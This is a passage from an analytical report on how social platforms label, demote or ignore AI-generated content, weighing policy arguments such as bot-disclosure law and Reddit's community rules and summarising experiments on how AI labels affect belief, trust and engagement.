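| Example | Penalty for hiding AI use | Category rule | Limits on mass production | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-alert bot | No effect | No effect, because forecasters wrote the words | At risk, because every alert looks alike | No effect |
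| The nurse's translated post | No effect as text; an unlabelled synthetic voice could cost her reach | No effect unless the platform mistakes it for wholly generated | Probably none, though stock phrases might count against her | Some readers may not see it if the platform tags translations as AI |
| Labelled AI influencer | Keeps her reach | Loses recommendations | Depends on how repetitive she is; on YouTube, no payment for health or money advice | Fewer views from people who want less AI |
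| Fake retired teacher | No effect if the rule covers only images, video and audio | Loses recommendations once the platform identifies him, if the rule covers text | Loses reach if he posts in bulk; otherwise little effect | No effect until the platform identifies him |

Limits on mass production would hurt the weather bot most, although it is probably the most useful of the four accounts. It exactly fits a strict reading of "made with a template". Its followers would still get the alerts, but people in the path of a storm who had never heard of it might not. A sensible platform would exempt official alerts, which means judging how useful an account is as well as how repetitive.

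Before LinkedIn added the button, it adjusted its algorithm to penalise clichéd, AI-like language, TechCentral.ie reports. Machine translation can flatten a person's style into that sort of English, so under rules like LinkedIn's, the nurse might lose readers she used translation to reach.

The fake teacher deceives people but has the least to fear, because he posts text that he can vary and has no reason to identify himself. If he used an AI-generated face on Instagram, the persona rule would apply only once Instagram had spotted the face.

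### Wrongly demoted creators

Critics worry that platforms will demote people who did nothing wrong. Snap concedes that "no detection system is perfect", and Instagram that its systems "may not always get this right". Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, says stricter enforcement could bring more false positives. Meta made a similar mistake with "Made with AI", but that only put a misleading label on creators' posts, whereas under the December rule they would lose viewers.

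Defenders of demotion reply that it is easier to undo than removal. The post stays up, Meta now exempts minimal edits, and creators get a notice and a review. Instagram, Spotify and Meta offer some form of appeal, and EU law adds further rights. Snap's announcement does not mention a notice or an appeal.

The reply is fair but leaves two problems. Early reactions affect how far a post spreads, so restoring eligibility a week later may not restore the audience it would have had, especially for news. The second problem is specific to Meta's design. A photographer whose real picture Meta wrongly flags can wait for a review or regain reach by declaring the picture AI-generated. A photographer in a hurry has a reason to make the false declaration, which would put an AI label on a genuine photograph. Meta could reduce the temptation by restoring reach while a review is pending, but people hiding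 AI use would then appeal to buy time.

### Hidden demotion

Creators notice when a platform removes a post, but if a post reaches 300 people instead of 3,000, they may blame the topic, the time of day or bad luck. LinkedIn does not reveal exactly how members' reports affect reach, and Srinivasan, its chief product officer, has said only that various factors play a role.

Companies have a reason to keep the formula secret, since spammers could write around it and rivals could organise clicks against a competitor's posts. LinkedIn says it has safeguards against targeted misuse. But a platform can tell an author that it has limited a post without revealing how it calculated the limit, as Meta's notices roughly do. LinkedIn is moving in the same direction by telling authors in a post's analytics when members flag it as AI slop. It will also warn people privately when it thinks they use AI too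 heavily and their content seems inauthentic. Neither message necessarily tells an author how much reach a post lost.

### Platforms that promote their own AI tools

Many companies that limit AI content also encourage people to make it. Meta has built its AI chatbot into Instagram and Facebook. In July 2026 it withdrew an Instagram tool that generated images from other people's public accounts, but it kept more than 30 other AI effects. Critics say a platform shifts the blame to its users when it penalises content made with tools it supplied.

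LinkedIn's experience gives the complaint some support. Its AI writing tools contributed to the wave of low-quality posts, according to TechCentral.ie's *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez's *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (2026) reports that LinkedIn responded by replacing "enhance your post" with a feature that proofreads without changing the writer's voice. That change reduces generic posts at the source without causing any author to lose reach by mistake.

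A company can reasonably offer an AI editing tool and decline to recommend fully generated videos, but the conflict of interest gives outsiders a reason to check how each company draws the line. Snap exempts content enhanced or edited with "Snapchat's AI creative tools". One practical reason for this wording is that Snap can easily recognise its own edits. But the announcement leaves unclear how Spotlight will treat a real video edited with a competitor's AI tool. If Snap limits only wholly generated videos, that video should stay eligible too. If Snap limits it, the rule favours Snap's products over its rivals'.

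## The case for ignoring how a post was made

A platform that ignores how posts are made still enforces its other rules, such as those against scams and impersonation, but it treats typed, filmed and generated posts alike. Supporters of this approach want rules about what a post says and does, and see no need for rules about how it was made.

### Judging a post by what it does

A fake investment advert costs its victims the same whether the scammer hired an actor or generated one, and platforms ban it either way. Platforms already have rules against most of the harms that people fear from machine-generated posts. A rule about how posts are made would therefore change the outcome only for posts that break no other rule, and many of those are harmless or useful. Correct instructions for resetting a router work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote them. The University of Kent's *AI-generated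 content, trust and authorship* opens with a colleague sending technical documentation that is AI-generated, checked and useful, and the writer asks, "Why would I worry?"

Readers also can't use an origin label to decide whether to believe a post, since a correct summary of a new tax rule and an invented one would get the same label. Koltermann's (2026) article about a user study of AI image labels draws this distinction in its title, *Transparency Is Not the Same as Truth*.

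The value of some posts depends on who or what made them. A restaurant review is useful because somebody ate there, and a picture of a flood is evidence because a camera was present. Supporters of conduct rules can answer that a generated review breaks a rule against false claims of experience, which also applies to a person who reviews fifty restaurants without visiting any. This answer works less well for a photorealistic picture with no caption, because viewers take it for a real photograph even though nobody has made a claim in words. To cover that picture, the platform would have to treat a realistic appearance as a claim, which is close to the realism test that Instagram and TikTok already use.

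### When most posts involve some AI

Another argument starts from the premise that using AI to make content is now the norm. Bechmann, de Vreese and colleagues put that premise in the title of their 2026 brief for Denmark's national centre for AI in society, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content when AI is the Norm*. Anja Bechmann told Aarhus University that using AI to make content, fully or partly, "has almost become the norm", which makes it hard to design one label for every context. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite the brief among works that question how well labels work.

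If a label covers any use of AI, it will soon appear on most posts and stop distinguishing them. Suppose a feed holds 1,000 posts, 20 of them are misleading, and all 20 were made with some use of AI. If 100 posts carry the label, one labelled post in five is misleading, so the label is worth noticing. If 900 carry it, the figure falls to one in 45, close to the one in 50 for the whole feed. People also stop noticing signals they see all the time. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* argues that a label would then fail during an election or a breaking news event, when readers most need it.

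More detailed labels could restore some of the meaning. In *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of crediting AI use in social media feeds, creators valued being able to choose between options that described how they had used AI, but they still interpreted the categories differently. One participant regarded removing an object with AI as routine editing, because Photoshop users can do the same by hand, while the European Commission's guidelines count it as a substantive change. Bechmann also points to research showing that people ignore labels with too much information.

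This argument is strong against a label for any AI use but much weaker against a narrow one. For example, TikTok's rule about realistic material exempts scripts, captions and hashtags written with AI help, according to Gupta (2026), in *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule*. Such a label stays meaningful as long as most realistic footage comes from cameras. Bechmann raises these problems as questions about how to design labels and does not propose abandoning labels.

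Familiarity with AI does not make people indifferent to it either. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026) asked users of decentralised social networks, which are run by many independent operators rather than one company, when AI use is acceptable. Their expectations varied with what the AI was doing, but for generated content they often focused on disclosure. One user wanted people to explain their use of AI in both images and text.

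### People who write with AI

In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a large share of the AI-written text on the platform came from real people using language models to communicate, not automated accounts, according to PiunikaWeb's *X to roll out Made with AI labels to tackle AI-generated spam* (2026). If he is right, a rule aimed at machine text would affect many of those people.

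Some people who post with AI need the help. A person with dyslexia may ask a model to turn notes into clean paragraphs, and a person who can barely move her hands may dictate fragments for a model to join. Readers would learn from a label that AI was involved but not why, and the writer could explain only by describing a medical condition to strangers. If a man loses his voice to illness and narrates his videos with a synthetic copy of it, Instagram would require the same label on them as on videos whose narrator never existed.

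Second-language writers already face this burden in at least one place. In October 2026, the moderators of r/opensource, Reddit's general forum for open-source software, banned AI projects and told non-English speakers to "find a different community", explaining that they "cannot distinguish between AI-written and AI-translated" posts, as Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them*. The nurse who translates her posts from Portuguese would be unwelcome there, even if she wrote the originals herself.

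Supporters of origin rules would exempt translation and similar assistance, as many platforms do in some form. The r/opensource case shows the weakness of this exemption. It protects the nurse only if moderators can tell her post from a generated one or are willing to take her word for it, which would mean taking everyone else's word too. Automatic detectors would also make mistakes.

### Forced disclosure and anonymous speakers

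The free-expression argument against disclosure rules is older than ChatGPT. In 2018 Robert Hertzberg, a California state senator, introduced S.B. 1001. An early version of the bill would have banned using a bot to communicate with people online without disclosing that it was a bot. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

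The EFF argued that a bot's words are often "simply speech of natural persons processed through a computer program". People use bots for poetry, political speech and satire, and a compulsory label would spoil the joke of bots that make fun of anyone who can't resist arguing with them. Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* reported that the early version of the state's bill would also have outlawed Olivia Taters, a Twitter bot that talked like a teenage girl, merely for lacking a label. In a letter of 21 May 2018, the EFF added that making speakers say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech, so the Constitution requires courts to examine such laws closely.

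Enforcement also puts people who post anonymously at risk. Suppose a woman criticises her employer from an anonymous account, and someone reports it as a bot. The enforcer must then find out whether a person is behind it. Her surest way to clear herself is to reveal who she is, as the law professor Ryan Calo explains in Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*. If she stays silent, she risks the label or the penalty. People who run real bots also risk being identified, because the authorities need somebody to hold responsible.

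The EFF also doubted that platforms could apply the rule accurately. The early bill described a bot as something whose artificial identity a reasonable person could not discern, and the EFF's letter of 12 April 2018 asked how a platform could discern it. Supporters of the bill replied that mistakes would do little damage because the accused accounts would stay up with a warning label. The EFF answered that wrongly labelling an account as a bot still diminishes legitimate speech. For example, an activist would struggle to persuade readers who had been told she was a bot.

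Lamo and Calo (2019) argue in *Regulating Bot Speech* that laws requiring bots to disclose themselves fit poorly with states' stated goals, risk unmasking anonymous speakers, and "create a scaffolding for censorship" by companies and other governments. They grant that a disclosure duty seems harmless at first because it censors nothing, but a system for reporting and identifying suspected bots would also help anyone who wanted to silence a human critic. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that labelling laws would not help platforms find malicious bots any faster, because identifying bots is the hard part.

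These arguments give only limited support to a platform that wants to ignore AI. They concern laws, and the First Amendment limits governments, so a private platform can require labels if it likes. The anonymity problem still applies, because a platform that demands proof of humanity puts the woman in the same position. The claim that bots relay human speech has become less convincing. It fits a poetry bot whose author wrote the rules for its verses, but not the fake retired teacher, whose operator may never read what the language model posts under the teacher's name.

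The critics also accepted, or at least left room for, a rule about deceptive automated speakers, though they disagreed about how narrow it should be. Calo and Lamo wrote in BuzzFeed News that they were "not against intervention, including by government", provided that it addressed the specific harms bots cause. The EFF called the amended California law a crucial victory. The original version had targeted every bot regardless of its use, while the final one covers bots that deceive people about what they are in order to make a sale or influence a vote. Weaver (2018), a lawyer, reads the First Amendment literally where AI speech is concerned, yet he argued in *Everything Is Not Terminator* that California needed a bot law, only a better one.

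### Reddit leaves the question to its communities

Among large platforms, Reddit comes closest to ignoring how posts are written. According to Gupta, as of August 2026 it had no platform-wide AI policy and left the matter to each community's volunteer moderators. Slashdot's *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements* reports that using AI to write posts or comments does not break Reddit's sitewide rules.

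Reddit does care who is posting. In 2026 it began putting an "[App]" label on permitted automated accounts, saying that users should know when they are talking to a person, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. A permitted weather bot would carry this label. Accounts that behave suspiciously, for example by posting too quickly, may have to show that a human runs them. In July Reddit also began using its own AI against AI-written marketing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). AI chatbots cite Reddit more than most other sources, so marketers have a good reason to plant posts there.

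Within those limits, communities choose for themselves. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) found AI rules in 20% of 800 of the most popular communities. In *AI Rules?* (2024), Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 communities and found AI rules more often in large communities and in those about art or celebrities, and less often in those that offer social support. This pattern makes sense because members of a drawing forum come to see what people can draw, whereas a grieving person's post is worth reading even if a model tidied the grammar. A single sitewide rule would suit one of these communities badly.

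The r/opensource ban on AI projects shows what can go wrong when moderators judge posts by how they were made. It covers any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". More than a dozen commenters asked whether it now excluded the Linux kernel, the core of the best-known open-source operating system, because its creator uses AI to work on it. The moderators also required projects to be at least a year old and have roughly three or more contributors. The contributor requirement shut out a developer who had maintained a package alone for nine years without any AI. The moderator who announced the rules was asked how moderators would tell heavy AI use from light use, and said there was "no 'objective' way" to apply them.

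Volunteer moderators wrote these rules partly to reduce their own workload. They expected about 20 requests for exceptions a day and threatened to ban anyone who sent one. After the backlash they promised to revisit the rules, but the outcome was still unclear on 27 October, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026). Leaving the decision to communities therefore doesn't guarantee mild rules, but it does limit the damage of a bad rule, since developers can post in another forum.

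### X relies on notes from users

X lets most creators choose whether to label AI content, and it relies partly on Community Notes to correct misleading posts of any origin. It also judges the notes without regard to who wrote them. AI bots have been able to write notes since September 2025, though human raters must still approve the notes. A Tow Center analysis, described by Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight bot accounts wrote 5–10% of the notes the public saw each day.

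But X no longer ignores how every post was made. In March 2026 it began requiring creators in its revenue-sharing programme to disclose AI-generated videos of armed conflict. First-time offenders lose their payments for 90 days and repeat offenders lose them permanently, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). X finds breaches through Community Notes and AI signals in the files.

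X also adds "Made with AI" labels automatically. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 generated files in September 2026, it labelled seven. Users can remove a label they applied themselves but apparently not one X applied, according to tests in Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026).

### Harm that comes before the rule

The best objection to relying on conduct rules is that they act late and on one post at a time. Nobody complains until somebody has lost money or believed a false report, and few of the people who have already scrolled past will see a note or a removal. Some harms don't show up in any single post. If 300 invented parents each post one polite comment against a school's plan, every comment passes every test of truth and civility, but together they fake a majority. A disclosure rule would apply to each account before it posted anything.

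Part of the reply is that conduct rules can cover patterns as well as single posts. Spam rules already count volume and repetition, and Reddit's checks look at the behaviour of a whole account. Enforcement is also getting faster. Reddit has tested Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rule, in more than 700 communities. Moderators can have it remove posts automatically, according to Android Authority (2026). Rules Hub could then enforce a rule against invented personal stories within moments of posting, although it would sometimes make mistakes.

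Disclosure rules don't catch liars any faster than conduct rules do. The person behind the 300 fake parents will not label them, so the platform still has to find them first. Early disclosure mostly comes from people who never meant to deceive anyone.

The reply is weakest against a patient deceiver. The fake retired teacher can post twice a day, vary his wording and say nothing false about school policy. No pattern would give him away, and readers are misled only about who is talking to them. A platform can ban false identities of this kind without banning AI writing, which is roughly Reddit's approach. But to enforce the ban against a careful operator, it would have to check people who have done nothing suspicious, including the anonymous woman who criticises her employer.

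## What labels do to belief, trust and engagement

Supporters of labels expect people to believe a fake less once they know a machine made it, while creators fear that an honest label will drive away their audience. Researchers have tested both guesses, mostly by randomly assigning people to see the same post with or without a label. If the groups are large and their answers clearly differ, the label is almost certainly the reason.

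Researchers preregistered many of these experiments, meaning they published their predictions and analysis plans before collecting data, so they couldn't run dozens of comparisons and report only the striking ones. The results in this section concern labelled posts. The next section covers effects on unlabelled posts and on creators' willingness to disclose.

### Belief in misleading images

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, who had separated process labels from harm labels in their 2023 policy brief, later tested both kinds. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments they ran in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged as misleading, either with or without a small banner under the image. Everyone then did an unrelated task, to take their minds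 off the label, and rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

The effects are in standard deviations, and one standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between one person's answer and the average. An effect of 0.1 is therefore small compared with the ordinary differences between people, and an effect of 1 would be very large.

| Wording of the label | Experiment | Drop in belief (standard deviations) |
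|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | 0.14 |
| "False" | First | 0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | 0.27 |
| Edited or digitally altered, and could mislead | Second | 0.28 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | Second | 0.34 |

Every label lowered belief a little. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 standard deviations moves an average viewer from the 50th percentile of belief among people who saw the unlabelled post to about the 44th, and a drop of 0.34 moves them to about the 37th. The difference between the effects of "AI-Generated" and "False" was small enough to be chance.

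In the second experiment, the researchers built their labels from separate parts. On average, the words about AI lowered belief by 0.18 and the words about misleading people lowered it by 0.14. A label with both parts had the largest effect, but neither part increased the other's effect.

A process label is meant to describe only how a picture was made, but it also made people doubt what the picture showed. Participants told Wittenberg and colleagues that the "AI-Generated" label had helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the post was true. The doubt was justified in these experiments because every image was misleading. The experiments can't show whether the label made people better judges or only more suspicious, because nobody saw an accurate AI image.

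*It Works When It Works*, which reports two online experiments on political images, found a different result. Labels made people think that humans had played a smaller part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it. The labels did not change how true people thought the image was. One possible reason for the difference is that Wittenberg and colleagues asked about a specific claim in the post's caption, which people could reject outright.

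### Videos that viewers know are fake

People can accept that a video is fake and still let it affect their judgement. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on this, with 175, 275 and 223 people. In the first two, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of John Carter, a fictional local official, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers had made the video by swapping one actor's face for another's. Before watching, some people read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", with a short explanation of the term.

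Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". The second experiment produced these averages:

| What people saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Fake confession, no warning | 2.14 |
| Fake confession, warning about that video | 0.62 |
| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |

The warning removed only about three-fifths of the confession's effect, although a person who knows a confession is fabricated has no reason to count it as evidence.

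Some participants may have distrusted the warning, so the researchers looked separately at people who saw it and said they thought the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people still judged Carter guilty because of what the video showed, compared with 12 of the 100 people who could not hear the confession. The third experiment, in Britain, used a wholly AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing that she had been seen eating meat. Among viewers who saw no warning, 87.5% believed the fake confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who saw one.

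All three experiments used only fictional material, which is a weakness. Film viewers will call a character guilty even though they know an actor plays him, and some participants may have judged Carter the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups were also small, with as few as 34 people.

A larger follow-up dealt with the second problem. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,250 people in Britain read an account of a hit-and-run accident. Most of them then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a politician, again fictional, as the driver. A warning that the video was probably fake lowered ratings of the politician's guilt considerably, but people who had read it still thought him guiltier than people who saw no video did.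 *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes another experiment in which deepfakes reduced support for the candidates they targeted, and fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

Warnings also made genuine evidence less persuasive. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real video of the actor confessing was a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. The drop was smaller in the third experiment, from 2.00 to 1.56, and could have been due to chance. A platform that wrongly labels a real recording could therefore do considerable harm to the person who filmed it.

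A general notice that deepfakes exist made people trust the video they watched less, whether it was real or fake, but it did not make them more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such notices.

These warnings were much blunter than anything most platforms use. They appeared on their own before the video started, opened with "WARNING" in capitals and defined a deepfake. The small "AI info" tag on an Instagram post would probably remove less of a fake's influence.

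### Persuasion by text

Most political posts are written arguments, and an argument can be sound whoever wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested whether an argument's stated author changes how much it persuades readers. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 0 to 100, with one of four policy positions, such as paying salaries to college athletes. Everyone then read an argument for the position written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and answered again. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the argument, a third that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about the author.

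In a 2025 preprint, Gallegos and colleagues report that labeling an argument as AI-generated made almost no difference to how much it persuaded people. The arguments moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and the AI label increased that effect by 0.11 points compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably consistent with the data, ran from a loss of 1.73 points to a gain of 1.96. Even at the bottom of that range, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the argument's effect. Of the people who were told who wrote the argument, 92% believed what they were told. Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share the message didn't change significantly either.

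The AI label lowered the effect by 1.04 points compared with the "human expert" label, but this difference could be due to chance. The exception was older people, whose views moved 3.13 points less when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had written the argument.

Several features of the experiment may have hidden a penalty from the label. The label described the model as an expert, which is more flattering than "AI-generated". Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, notes that the texts were deliberately factual and logical, which may have protected them from the suspicion people usually feel towards AI. Few people had firm views on the topics. Of the readers who saw no label, 31% guessed that an AI wrote the text, so the label added less information.

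Gallegos and colleagues expect a label to hurt personal, human-sounding appeals more. The fake retired teacher writes that kind of post. If he cites published test scores to argue that a reading programme fails, a label probably won't weaken his argument. But when he relies on thirty years in the classroom, a label would take away his evidence if readers believed it, because that experience is invented.

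### Trust in accurate content

Most of these samples came from people who sign up for paid online surveys, who may differ from the wider public. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) avoided this problem by using a panel recruited from randomly chosen British addresses. In mid-2024, 3,861 adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

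The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in learning more about basic income fell by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. People's general worry about misinformation did not change. As in the American experiment on persuasion, the label did not change support for the policy, although here it did lower people's opinion of the text.

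Wang and colleagues also had half the participants first read a short passage explaining what generative AI is and that news outlets use it. They expected this to make people more suspicious of the label, but it made them less so. Their figures imply that the label lowered accuracy scores by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the passage and by only about 0.08 among those who had. In mid-2024 more than half of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, so part of the penalty may have come from unfamiliarity. If so, it has probably shrunk since.

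In an experiment in China between March and May 2024, 433 people each read eight posts about food safety and disease, written by GPT-4 in the style of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X. Four posts were accurate and four repeated rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software decided at random whether each post carried a red notice that it "was detected as being generated by AI". On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, the notice lowered people's ratings of the true posts by about 0.2 points and raised their ratings of the false ones, which would make such a label worse than none.

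The first half of that result is easy to accept, because the British experiment also found that a label made an article seem less accurate. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another study in which people became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. The claim about false posts has much less support. It conflicts with Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, where every label reduced belief in false posts, and with the study described in *Unspectacular Feed*, where labels reduced belief in false claims as well as true ones.

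The Chinese researchers had predicted the opposite and explained their result afterwards. They suggest that people see machines as objective, so a label makes a false factual claim sound more authoritative. They also suggest that this attitude is more common in China than in the West. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. It also included only four false posts, so an oddity in one or two of them could have strongly affected the result.

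The choice of posts suggests a simpler explanation. In a trial run with 50 people, the researchers kept true posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label made readers less sure of their judgement, so that they gave answers nearer the middle of the scale, ratings of true posts would fall and ratings of false posts would rise, even if nobody thought that AI was objective. The result held up in two statistical checks, one of which allowed for differences between posts, but the researchers say that eight posts are too few for that check to reveal much. Until somebody repeats the experiment with more posts, it is reasonable to accept that labels make true posts less credible and to doubt that they make false posts more credible.

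Trust in the label is different from trust in the post. Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Synthetic Content*, showed 911 people social media posts with one of ten label designs or none. The designs varied in tone, colour and icon, position and amount of detail. Labels made people more likely to think that AI had made or edited the content, but how much they trusted the label depended on its design.

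### What people say they would do

Researchers measure engagement either by asking people whether they would like, share or comment on a post or by counting what people do on a real platform. Asking is cheaper and lets researchers vary only the label. But people may not know what they would do, or may give the answer that sounds responsible.

In most of these surveys, a plain AI label hardly changes people's answers. Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-Generated" label lowered people's stated willingness to share a misleading post by 0.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.07 in the other, and both differences could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the labels that did not mention AI, including "Manipulated" and "False", reduced stated sharing and liking. Gamage and colleagues found no significant change in any form of engagement, and neither did *It Works When It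 Works*.

Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a much bigger effect. They showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in another, with the same pictures labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article for Copenhagen Business School, where the researchers work, reports these drops in emotional engagement compared with the human label:

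| Type of post | AI-enhanced | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | about 24 percentage points | about 46 points |
| Informative, such as an explanation of a product | about 13 points | about 27 points |

In both rows, the "AI-enhanced" label causes about half the loss that "AI-generated" does, so the wording matters to people like the nurse who translates her posts with AI. Her posts about her patients and night shifts belong in the emotional row. Tagging them "AI-generated" would misdescribe them and could lose her far more of her readers' sympathy than tagging them as translated with AI. When the label appeared only after people had seen an AI-enhanced emotional post, the loss was about 13 points smaller. The delay made no difference for fully generated posts.

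Vaguely worded labels may put people off. In experiments with 760 people on simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that people avoided content with an ambiguous AI label more than content with a clear label or no label.

Emotion does not always make the penalty worse. Zhao, Zhou and Wang found that naming an AI as author had less effect on conspiratorial or partisan posts, and that people wanted to share these posts even when they thought an AI had written them. The two results are compatible if the posts evoke different emotions. A post about a sunset appeals partly because somebody was there to see the sunset, but an angry post about a political opponent can please a reader who agrees with it, whoever wrote it.

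At least one experiment, in Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI*, found that telling viewers that AI had made a short video could raise engagement, perhaps because some of them were curious, while lowering their opinion of its quality.

### What people actually do

The best evidence about real behaviour comes from TikTok. Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024), in *Made with AI*, compared how audiences responded to posts before and after the platform made creators disclose AI-generated content. According to the newsletter Science Says, in *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the study covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts and found that the label reduced likes by 7–8%.

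TikTok's labels were not assigned at random, so the creators who disclosed may have differed from those who did not, and viewers' attitudes to AI may have changed over the same months. To separate the label's effect from these other causes, Carney and colleagues (2026) ran eight preregistered experiments, and they report that engagement fell in these too. The experiments and the platform data have different weaknesses, so their agreement is the strongest evidence that labels reduce engagement.

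The experiments also suggest that viewers engaged less because they felt less parasocial connection, the one-sided bond a follower feels with a creator, and not because they thought the content was worse or disliked AI in general. According to Science Says, people thought creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool sounded difficult to use, as with some of Photoshop's AI filters.

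If effort and connection are the cause, some accounts should lose little from a label. A weather bot's followers want the forecast and have no bond with whoever sends it. The labelled AI influencer's followers already know she isn't real, and Science Says cautions that the finding may not apply to accounts where people expect AI. A real creator has the most to lose if her followers value her own work and she uses AI for part of it.

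Readers don't seem to avoid AI writing when nobody points it out. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) links AI writing with more engagement in a large set of LinkedIn posts. AI may not be the cause, since people who use it may also post more often or choose more popular subjects. But the result fits the view that people react to learning that a machine was involved rather than to anything they notice in the text.

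The only large randomised test on a commercial site had nothing to do with posts. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, worked with a car-sales platform in Asia from November 2024 to August 2025. Each of 152,634 users saw either no summary of customer reviews or one of six versions. Some versions listed a car's strengths and weaknesses and some only its strengths, and each kind carried an "AI-Generated" label, a "Human Editor-Generated" label or no label. For summaries that listed both strengths and weaknesses, the results were:

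| Label on the summary | Share of car-page visits that led to a dealer appointment | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51% | 70 |
| "Human Editor-Generated" | 2.41% | 97 |
| "AI-Generated" | 2.97% | 38 |

The AI label increased dealer appointments by about a fifth and cut purchases by almost half. Choi and colleagues think buyers believed the AI had read every review and so took both the praise and the criticism more seriously. In their view, the praise was enough to bring buyers to a dealer, but the criticism put them off spending about $62,000.

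The appointment figures are fairly reliable because they rest on thousands of events. The purchase figures rest on a few dozen sales in each group, so the true loss could be much smaller than half. According to the slides, the AI label also boosted purchases when the summary listed only strengths, but the counts were 87 with the AI label and 85 with no label, a negligible difference. The experiment is a poor guide to social feeds because a summary of reviews has no creator whose followers could feel let down. It does show that people sometimes believe a text more when they know a machine wrote it, at least when the machine is condensing hundreds of opinions.

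### How often anyone taps the label

Meta's figures for October 2024 are still the best available count of how people use a label in a real feed. Over 29 days, Meta recorded more than 1 trillion views of the "AI info" label on Instagram and more than 60 million actions, such as clicking to learn more:

60 million ÷ 1 trillion = 0.00006, or 0.006%

That is about one action for every 17,000 views. Facebook's rate was similar, with 26 million actions from 380 billion views. Threads, with far fewer labelled posts, had 480,000 actions from 150 million views, or about one action for every 300 views.

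Sørensen's article mistakenly presents Meta's 0.006% as the share of users who engaged with the label. That figure is the share of views, and one person can see the label hundreds of times a month. If a billion people had each seen it 1,000 times and 60 million of them had tapped it once, 6% of users would have tapped it, even though taps would be only 0.006% of views. Meta hasn't published the number of people who tapped, so the share of users is unknown.

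Meta also counts a view whenever the label appears on the screen, even if no one notices it. Some participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments said they had missed the label at first, although they were looking at a single post in a survey. People scrolling through hundreds of posts would presumably miss it more often.

### Why the results differ

Where researchers checked, most people understood an AI label and believed it. The label usually made people believe the post slightly less, whether the post was true or false. Their opinions on the issue it discussed barely changed, and its creator lost some likes. Findings differ mostly in the size of these effects, and much of that variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

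The researchers in Copenhagen compared an AI label with a label crediting a human, which is a bigger contrast than users see in a feed, where ordinary posts carry no label. The difference can matter, because in the persuasion experiment the AI label did slightly worse than the "human expert" label but no worse than no label. A platform can better predict the effect of its own rule from the comparison with unlabelled posts.

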